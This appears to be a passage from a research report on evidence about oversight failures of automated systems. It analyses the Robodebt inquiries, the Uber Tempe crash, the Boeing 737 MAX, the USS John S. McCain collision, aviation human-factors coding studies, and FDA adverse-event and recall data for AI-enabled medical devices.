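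The National Anti-Corruption Commission also had a narrow task and examined only the conduct of six people at particular points in 2015, 2017 and 2018. Its report is more than 440 pages long, but anyone who coded the Robodebt case from it alone would mark the interface as not examined.

Courts have a different limit because the parties choose the witnesses, whereas a statutory inquiry can summon them itself. The High Court of Justice's *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier judgment in the same litigation, describes how one subpostmaster, Pamela Stubbs, repeatedly tried to find out how her shortfalls arose. The Post Office did not call any of the staff who had dealt with her, so the judge could not know what they had understood about similar cases and declined to speculate.

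Even an inquiry that can summon anyone depends heavily on what people wrote down. The royal commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, had told the consultancy PwC in 2017 not to deliver a critical report on Robodebt. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded records of any such instruction, PwC produced eight documents, none of which mentioned one. The commission also asked Campbell whether a senior colleague, Malisa Golightly, had told her that DSS no longer thought legislation necessary. Campbell did not remember, and Golightly had died. The later investigators had most of the same papers as the royal commission but reached different conclusions about four people, because the papers do not show conclusively what those people knew or intended.

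Officials can also keep an awkward opinion out of the record by leaving it unfinished. DSS left the Clayton Utz advice as a draft, and DHS never took delivery of PwC's report. The royal commission recommended giving departments three months either to finalise a draft legal advice or to record why they decided not to. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes a government bill that would also give officials a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman. These measures would help an outsider who is already asking questions, but they would not show what a welfare recipient saw on the screen when she confirmed her annual income, because DHS had not run the user tests that might have recorded it.

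### Does it matter that two of the systems were ordinary software?

Robodebt calculated debts by arithmetic and Horizon was an accounting system, so neither used machine learning. The Dutch risk model did, but it did not produce the tax administration's repayment rule. A reader could reasonably doubt that these cases provide much evidence about oversight of AI.

Andrews (2022) argues in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that government systems affecting people should follow explicit rules, or at least be checked against such rules, because the same inputs then always give the same result. She says machine learning does not guarantee this. The contrast is less sharp than she makes it, since a trained model can often give repeatable results if nobody updates it. Robodebt did follow explicit rules, but it consistently applied the wrong one to hundreds of thousands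 of people. Her alternative requirement, testing the outputs against the law, would have caught the error.

The lesson about escalation and governance applies well to learned models. Managers who ignored a lawyer's warning about a simple averaging formula could not blame technical complexity, and a more complicated system would not have made them more attentive. The lesson about detection applies less well, because DSS's lawyers could recognise the problem with Robodebt in 2014 from a description of the method and a copy of the Act. A lawyer reviewing a learned risk score would first have to find out what determined it, and the Dutch reviewers had only the score.

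## Transport accident investigations: Uber in Tempe, the Boeing 737 MAX and the USS John S. McCain

Transport investigators often have a record of what the person using the system saw and did, which the Robodebt commissioners lacked. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a camera was filming the operator in the driver's seat, and the car's computers recorded how the software classified the pedestrian in the seconds before impact.

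### How an accident board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US federal agency that investigates aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It does not assign blame or legal liability, and the law bars courts from admitting its accident reports in civil claims for damages. Engineers read the recorders, while human-performance specialists work out what the driver or pilot could see, how much they had slept and what training they had received. The Board's members then adopt a report that states a *probable cause* and, separately, any contributing factors, which together can include both a misleading display and negligent management.

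One serious crash is enough to start an accident investigation, so its cases are less skewed towards long-ignored warnings than those of public inquiries.

Companies under investigation take part as "parties" because they understand the technology. In the Tempe case, the parties included Uber, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Uber supplied most of the data behind the timeline. Its data on the car's speed and movements matched Volvo's separate recorders when investigators compared them. Volvo's recorders could not confirm how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian.

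### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on a Sunday, a Volvo struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own self-driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash.

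| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The radar detected Herzberg; the software did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It again treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
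| 1.5 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane; it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, too close to steer around; it held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Two design choices explain why the software failed to predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, and treated the object as new. The path of someone walking steadily across a road is easy to predict from her last few positions, but each change left the software with only one.

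Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Uber also limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have lost ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, about 8 mph, and hit her at roughly 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would not have prevented a serious collision. The better opportunity was in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the radar and other sensors had detected her but the software had not recognised the danger.

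The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a crash dummy. By December Uber had fixed both problems by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo which commands the brakes should prioritise.

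#### The operator

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to start responding and avoid the crash. The operator had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she did so 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it.

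The safety operator's phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its records showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the conclusion that she was watching it is based on her gaze and the streaming records. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone. If so, Uber's messages were part of the distraction. But she had told the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she was not looking there.

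The investigators called the Uber safety driver's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which helps to explain why looking away might have felt safe, although she also knowingly broke a rule by streaming a show.

#### The company and the state

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019), Uber gave both jobs to one person. Fortune also notes that Cruise, a rival developer, used two people. Uber said a new tablet had made note-taking easier and the change let it run more cars.

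The second operator had often been looking at a laptop and so did not always watch the road, but her presence would have discouraged a colleague from streaming a television show. Removing her also gave the remaining operator more work, because that person now had to look away from the road to record events.

Uber had cameras that could have replaced some of this supervision. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers reviewed videos and identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. Although they knew that operators used phones, they usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible breach. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

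Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber required operators to take a drug test after a crash, but the supervisor who came to the scene did not ask for one. A police specialist saw no sign of impairment, so the missing test had no bearing on the cause, but it is further evidence that managers did not enforce their own rules.

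Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies testing with a person in the car. An order the governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing without anyone inside to certify that they met a few basic safety conditions. The state relied mainly on the human operator for safety but did not ask how a company would keep that person attentive. California already required a permit and operator training. Pennsylvania introduced guidance four months after the crash, and officials there told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had strongly influenced the guidance.

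The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. This ranking is debatable, because the NTSB also concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. If so, an inattentive operator was a foreseeable result of Uber's design. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". However, the operator was streaming television, which most people don't do while driving, even if they find the job monotonous. Uber rarely checked on its operators, so it is unknown how many of them did this.

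The technology news site The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before Herzberg's death to complain about frequent collisions and about operators whom the company had not properly trained. The NTSB's report does not mention this warning. The email concerned the same weakness in supervision, though it did not specifically predict this crash, and it reached people who could have suspended testing.

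### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

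The Tempe operator's case fits much of this description. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. None of the people at Uber who had removed the second operator or left the videos unwatched faced a criminal charge over the death.

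Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits this case imperfectly, because she was writing about people with limited control. The Tempe operator could have braked at any moment, and would probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road. But she had no control over the software's treatment of pedestrians, the disabled emergency brakes or the number of people in the car. The concept is most persuasive here as a criticism of how the authorities distributed responsibility, though it does not show that the operator had none.

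Making human oversight a legal condition for using a system creates a practical danger. A company can meet the condition by putting a person in the operator's seat. If that person fails, the company can point to the failure as the cause of an accident, so it has less reason to ask whether anyone could do the job for hours at a time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional control software with no machine learning.

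Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, placed further forward, which changed how it handled at a steep *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS was meant to make it handle like earlier 737s by moving part of the tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

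Under an international convention, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, so Indonesia and Ethiopia each wrote an accident report. In the United States, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The committee had obtained internal Boeing documents that let it trace decisions back years. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the report and its leading Republican distanced himself from it, so the report's general judgements about Boeing's culture should be treated with more caution than the documents it reproduces.

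#### An alert that most aircraft did not show

Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The software mistakenly linked the alert to an optional cockpit gauge, so it worked only on aircraft with the gauge. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and planned to correct it in a 2020 software update. It did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

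The missing alert was clearly an interface defect, but it is less clear how much a working one would have helped the pilots. They would not have learned from it that MCAS existed or how to stop it, and they already had several other warnings to deal with. Indonesia's investigators thought it could have helped the maintenance staff. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and the interface defect may have kept that fault from being escalated. If the alert had appeared then, the crew could have logged it, and engineers would have had a reason to check the sensor.

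The previous crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, regained control by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Their log entry left out both this action and the most serious warning they had received, so the next crew took over the aircraft without knowing what had nearly gone wrong.

#### Four seconds

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and begin the right response within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

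In September 2019, the NTSB, which assisted both foreign investigations, identified another problem with the assumption. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the tail, but without the alerts that a failed sensor would also set off. In the accidents, the pilots faced a vibrating control column, conflicting speed readings and a nose that kept dropping. Boeing could not predict how quickly they would find the cause from an average reaction time in a simpler test. The validation failure and the interface defect are hard to separate, since testing the whole cockpit would have revealed how confusing it was.

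#### What Boeing did not tell regulators and pilots

Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds.

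According to Kroll and colleagues, one of Boeing's arguments to regulators was that a similar system had worked well on its KC-46 military tanker. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, so evidence that it was safe could not show that the 737 MAX's single-sensor version was safe too.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came less than five months after the Lion Air crash.

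Ethiopian and American officials still disagree about the pilots' role. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB accepted that MCAS played a central part but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had not adequately examined the crew's performance. Each country had a reason to prefer its own emphasis, since the Ethiopian state owned the airline and Boeing was an American manufacturer. Neither view changes the main finding about the design, because Boeing's safety case depended on how ordinary pilots would react to a failure.

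### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. One sailor was struggling to both steer and control the engines on a touch screen, so the captain ordered a second sailor, at the next console, to take over the engines.

The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The first sailor found that his controls did nothing and reported that the ship had lost steering, but the steering still worked from the console beside him. The ship had needed a little right rudder to hold its course, and it began to turn left because the rudder had returned to the centre during the transfer. The captain ordered the crew to slow down. The screen was controlling the two propellers separately, and the second sailor at first slowed only the left one, which made the ship turn left faster. It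 crossed in front of the tanker about three minutes after the first report of trouble. Ten sailors died in the collision and 48 were injured.

#### The probable cause and the touch screen

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The contributing factors were the crew's confusion, their failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, and their use of a "backup manual" steering mode, which allowed one console to take over steering without confirmation at the other.

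Criticism of the touch screen's design appears further down in the report, among the numbered findings, rather than in any of these statements. Finding 23, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that the design of the steering and thrust controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". WorkBoat's account of the report also lists interface design among the safety issues, alongside training, fatigue and Navy oversight.

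A researcher who coded the case from its probable cause would therefore record a governance breakdown and either miss the interface defect or notice only that the crew had chosen an unsuitable mode. The trade publication Riviera, reporting on the same investigation, instead identified touch screens as the cause in its headline.

The interface defect was a more direct cause of the John S. McCain collision than of the other cases. When steering was accidentally transferred to the next console, the first sailor could have said so and taken it back in seconds if his screen had made the transfer obvious. Better training could have had the same effect, which is probably why the NTSB named the Navy first among the causes. Several of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from the USS Antietam, which had a different steering system, and the Navy had not trained them enough on the new one.

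However, gCaptain, a maritime news site, points out that ships had used this bridge system for years without a major incident, because sailors found ways to cope. So the screen did not make a collision inevitable, but this record is weak evidence that it was safe, because nobody reports how often sailors transferred control by accident in open water, noticed, and took it back.

After asking crews across the fleet about their touch-screen throttles, the Navy later announced that it would replace them with mechanical ones, which supports the interface finding. Mechanical throttles would make it easier to see and feel that the two propellers were running at different speeds, but would not by themselves stop one console from taking over steering from another. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering publisher, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy, including one about a standard for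 designing marine controls around their users.

#### Who investigated whom

The Navy concluded in its own report, which gCaptain reproduced in November 2017, that the collision resulted primarily from "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", which are mainly faults of people on the ship. The NTSB, which has no responsibility for running warships, listed failures in the Navy's oversight first. A separate Navy review did criticise training and readiness across the fleet, so the Navy and the NTSB differed in emphasis.

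Members of the ship's crew also faced consequences. Professional Mariner reported that the captain and the chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The captain had far more control than the typical operator Elish describes, but neither man had designed the screen or decided how much training the Navy would provide for it.

In 2015, two years before the collision, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Navy ships based overseas spent so much time on operations that they had no dedicated training periods. After the collision, its auditors testified that 37 per cent of the combat and seamanship certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. The Navy had known about the general training problem, but there is no sign that anyone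 had warned it about this particular screen.

The NTSB released its full report on the USS John S. McCain collision with redactions because the Navy had designated parts of the report as controlled information.

### When there is no operator

Some more recent self-driving cars have no human operator who could be blamed for a crash. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations. Some of the taxis had hit gates, chains and other obstacles that a competent human driver would have avoided. Waymo corrected its software and recalled more than 1,200 vehicles, and NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025.

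NHTSA was looking for a defect in the vehicle and a remedy for it. Such an investigation can establish that software fails to recognise a chain across a road, but it does not normally cover which engineer first noticed the problem or whether managers ignored her. Staff still oversee a driverless car in the broad sense, since they review its incidents and decide when to stop the fleet. But no in-car camera records their work, and a short defect investigation omits most of their decisions. All four failure types would therefore be hard to code from such an investigation.

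### Coding the three crashes

| Failure type | Tempe | Boeing 737 MAX | USS John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface defect | Looked for and not found. The operator was not using the tablet, and it displayed nothing that needed her attention | Found. The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | Found. The touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely |
| Missing escalation | Found, by The Information. A manager's email reached executives five days before the crash | Found. Boeing knew of the alert fault in 2017, and an engineer had questioned the single sensor | Found, by government auditors. The Navy had received warnings about training |
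| Governance breakdown | Found. No safety division, few checks on operators and little state oversight | Found. Boeing withheld information, and the FAA approved a system that its training officials did not understand | Found. The Navy did not oversee the ship effectively |
| Inadequate validation | Found. Uber tested on public roads without adequately assessing the known limits of its software | Found. Boeing did not test pilots' reactions with all the alerts a failed sensor would cause | Not examined in the Board's summary, which concerns training and procedures |

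The interface defect listed for Tempe is open to argument. The car gave the operator no alert when the software first recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB recorded this but drew no separate conclusion from it. An alert then would probably have changed little, because the operator looked up on her own about a second before the impact and had only begun to turn the wheel when the car hit Herzberg. An earlier alert could have helped, but it would have required the software to recognise the danger sooner.

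The escalation entries depend more than the others on people outside the accident boards. Two of the three would be blank without a journalist in one case and congressional auditors in another. Accident investigators are well equipped to reconstruct the last few minutes at the controls, but they are much less consistent in tracing how warnings moved through an organisation over several years.

The NTSB also ranked similar causes differently. In Tempe it put the person at the controls first and the organisation second, while in the McCain case it did the reverse. A reasonable explanation is that the Tempe operator broke a clear rule, whereas the sailors were confused by equipment they had not learned to use. Still, the choice of probable cause is a judgement about emphasis. Someone who counted only probable causes would classify Tempe as human error and the McCain case as organisational failure,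 although each report describes both kinds of cause.

### How often aviation investigators name the organisation

Researchers have tried to count such causes across hundreds of accidents. Many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US military aviation. It turns James Reason's model into a list of categories at four levels:

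- unsafe acts, such as a pilot's wrong decision
- preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue or a badly designed display
- unsafe supervision
- organisational influences, such as budgets and procedures

An analyst reads an accident report and marks every category the report contains evidence for. Interface defects and organisational failures are at different levels, so one accident can count towards both.

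In *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Shappell and colleagues (2007) applied the scheme to 1,020 US commercial aviation accidents and found that most causes concerned the crew and the physical environment, while far fewer concerned supervision or the organisation. In *Pilot Error and Its Relationship with Higher Organizational Levels*, Li and Harris (2006) coded 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Supervisory and organisational problems were much more prominent in those accidents and were statistically associated with problems at the levels below.

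One explanation is that the accidents themselves differed. Of the 1,020 US accidents, 839 involved commuter or on-demand flights, often by small companies. A firm with three aircraft has fewer layers of management in which a warning can get lost than an air force, which has commanders, training schools and a long chain of supervision. The firm's pilot may also be flying alone.

The other explanation is that HFACS can only classify what investigators wrote down, and they rarely spend as long on the crash of a small aircraft as on that of an airliner. *Factors Associated with Pilot Error in Aviation Crashes* (Guohua Li and colleagues, 2001) found that pilot error was a factor in 38 per cent of major airline crashes, 74 per cent of commuter and air taxi crashes, and 85 per cent of crashes in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. Pilots of small aircraft may well make more mistakes,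 because they have less training and no colleague to correct them. But the same pattern would appear if investigators more often looked no further than the pilot when the accident was small.

These studies cannot separate the two explanations, so a low organisational share is not good evidence that organisational causes are rare. A fairer test would be to send full investigation teams to a random sample of minor accidents and compare their findings with the usual short reports. The Tempe crash is one example of how the findings could differ. The local police, who were considering whether to recommend charges, concluded in June 2018 that the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the operator had been watching the road. An HFACS analyst with only that conclusion would have recorded an unsafe act, but would have found evidence at all four levels in the NTSB's report, published 17 months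 later.

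## Medical device reports and recalls

A medical device that fails rarely gets an investigation like the one into the Tempe crash. More often its manufacturer sends a form to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The company may also recall the device if the fault is serious enough, which can mean correcting it, for example with a software update, or taking it off the market. These records contain much less detail than an accident report, but there are far more of them. They also cover many systems that use machine learning, unlike the records on Horizon or the 737 MAX. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised about 950 devices with AI functions.

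### Who must report, and what the codes cover

Manufacturers, importers, and hospitals and other facilities that use medical devices must by law report certain events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses. Reportable events can result from user error as well as from poor design, manufacture or labelling. Doctors and patients can also report events voluntarily.

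Researchers have found medical device reports in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public database. The FDA announced in March 2026 that a new system would replace MAUDE by the end of May. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the duty to report stayed the same, but the FDA stopped supporting some of the codes used in reports, so counts by code from before and after the change may not be comparable.

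Each report has an event type (usually death, injury or malfunction), a written description and codes for the problem. Researchers can translate the FDA's codes into an international scheme with 27 broad categories of device problem, including "computer software", "human-device interface" and "usage", as well as electrical faults, overheating and contamination. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so a hundred reports could mean that a device is dangerous or just that it is widely used.

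Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98 per cent of the reports, but this is hard to reconcile with its own table, where the four largest product categories make up 82 per cent. Either way, most of the reports concern a handful of products. The researchers point out that the two products' manufacturers may be more conscientious than others about reporting.

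Many of the forms are incomplete. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices overall. It is therefore often unclear whether a person who misread a screen was a nurse or a patient. The event types are also unreliable. Both reports marked as deaths involved users of the glucose meter, but one death turned out to be unrelated to the meter and nothing linked the other to it. Some events marked as malfunctions of the meter were users' mistakes, such as inserting an expired cartridge of test strips.

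Reports also often leave it unclear whether the AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 (25 per cent) to be potentially related to the AI, while 148 (34.5 per cent) contained too little information to tell. If the AI played a part in all the unclear cases, the share would rise to 60 per cent.

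### Device problems and use problems

An early analysis of MAUDE covered 266 events between January 2015 and October 2021, all involving devices that reviewers had confirmed used machine learning. The reviewers attributed 248 events (93 per cent) to the device and 18 (7 per cent) to how someone used it. Problems with the device's input data were the main contributor in 82 per cent of events.

A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 events. Its typical faults were a scanner arm that moved on its own, a broken part or a scan that stopped halfway. The reviewers counted these as data problems because the machine had failed to produce an image for the algorithm to read. Without that model, use problems would make up about a fifth of the events, so their low overall share is weak evidence that users and screens matter little.

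Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm to patients (relative risk 4.2, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems (56 per cent) and 33 of the 248 device problems (13 per cent).

The reporting rules could explain much of this difference. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was harmed. But if a nurse types in the wrong dose and corrects it a moment later, the device has not malfunctioned and probably nobody files a report. If harmless mistakes go unreported, users' mistakes look more dangerous than they are. Device problems also caused more of the harmful events overall, 33 of the 43.

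Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and they have an interest in blaming the user. In five of the events, people who were having heart attacks checked a home electrocardiogram and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The device could detect some irregular heartbeats but not heart attacks, and was labelled accordingly. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error, and the reviewers also classed them as use problems. However, one person reported delaying a trip to hospital because of the result. Someone with chest pain and no medical training could easily take "normal" to mean nothing was wrong, so there is a good case for calling this an interface defect.

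### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls can help test whether inadequate validation matters. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This does not necessarily require a test on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public documents for 903 AI devices, 97 per cent of which had taken this route. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) then compared recall rates for the same devices.

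| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Documents do not specify | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Manufacturers recalled devices without a study about three times as often as devices with one, a crude ratio of 7.8 to 2.6. The two groups had only 30 recalls between them, and a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.5 to 6 for this ratio.

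The crude ratio does not adjust for other differences between the devices. For example, manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone. Suppose that 60 of every 100 devices without a study included hardware, and only 20 of every 100 devices with a study did. At those rates, we would expect about eight recalls per 100 devices without a study and four per 100 with one, even if the studies made no difference.

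Ren and colleagues modelled the time between a device's authorisation and its recall, adjusting for more than 30 variables. The model produces hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that a device is twice as likely to face a recall at any given time as an otherwise similar one. For devices whose documents did not specify whether there had been a study, the ratio was 1.39 (95 per cent credible interval 0.84 to 3.52).

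For a typical device with no reported problems, the paper estimates the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, a ratio of about 1.3. This ratio, rather than the figure of 1.39, is the estimated effect of having no study. The adjustment has therefore removed most of the crude difference.

The paper calls missing study information one of the most significant factors associated with recalls, which is too strong. The interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. The researchers treated a factor as raising the risk if the probability that its ratio was above 1 was at least 80 per cent, a looser standard than the usual 95 per cent.

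Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger association between a lack of reported validation and recalls. In November 2024, they searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices and found recalls for 60. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

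#### Why the estimates differ

The raw data in the two studies agree better than the headline results suggest. Lee and colleagues used one category for devices with no reported validation, which probably included both devices with no study and devices whose documents didn't mention whether there was one. Combining those two groups in Ren and colleagues' data gives 30 recalled devices out of 398 and a crude odds ratio of 3.1, close to Lee's 2.8. Using odds instead of hazards makes little difference when recalls are this rare.

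Most of the gap probably arises because Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device included hardware, and Lee and colleagues did not. Ren and colleagues also used a model that shrinks weakly supported effects towards zero, to avoid finding patterns in noise with only 43 recalls and dozens of variables.

However, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their variables include problems reported after a device went on sale. Suppose a company never tests its scanner with hospital staff, the staff misuse it, complaints accumulate, and the company recalls it. A model that holds misuse constant will attribute the recall mostly to the misuse and little to the missing test, even though the missing test came first. The true effect of having no study could therefore lie anywhere between the adjusted estimate of 1.3 and the crude estimate of 3, and we cannot tell where from these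 data.

The studies also count different things. Lee and colleagues report 60 recalled devices and 182 recall events, an average of three per device, where an event is one pairing of a recall number with a device. Their figures for recalls within a year of clearance (43 per cent) and recalls involving diagnostic or measurement errors (109 of 182) are shares of events, so a few devices with many recalls can have a large effect on them. The causes are the ones the manufacturers gave.

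Companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recall events. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.9, about twice the figure for missing validation. The researchers suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch quickly, which would be a form of governance breakdown. But listed companies may also sell more units, and faults are more likely to be found in widely used devices. These explanations are hard to separate without data on use. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

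A missing clinical study is only a rough sign of inadequate validation, because a company may have run tests that its public summary leaves out. A reported study does not guarantee adequate validation either. Windecker and colleagues found that the documents did not specify the study design for about half of the 505 devices with a reported study, and only 12 of the studies were randomised trials. No document in this dataset shows whether a particular hospital tested a device on its own patients before relying on it. The recall studies support a link between limited evidence and later recalls, but they are too weak for a reliable estimate of its size.

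### Interface problems and usage problems

Ren and colleagues also recorded the kinds of problem reported for each device, using the international scheme of 27 categories. They combined MAUDE with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Three of the categories are relevant to comparing interface defects with other causes.

| Problem category | Devices with the problem | Recalled | Recall rate for all other devices |
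|---|---|---|---|
| Human-device interface | 7 | 4 (57%) | 4.4% |
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) | 3.6% |
| Computer software | 38 | 11 (29%) | 3.7% |

Interface problems have the highest recall rate of the three, but seven devices are too few to support a ranking. Four recalls out of seven is consistent with an underlying rate from about 18 to 90 per cent. For usage problems, the adjusted hazard ratio was 3.33, with an interval of 0.97 to 10.71, so that result is also uncertain.

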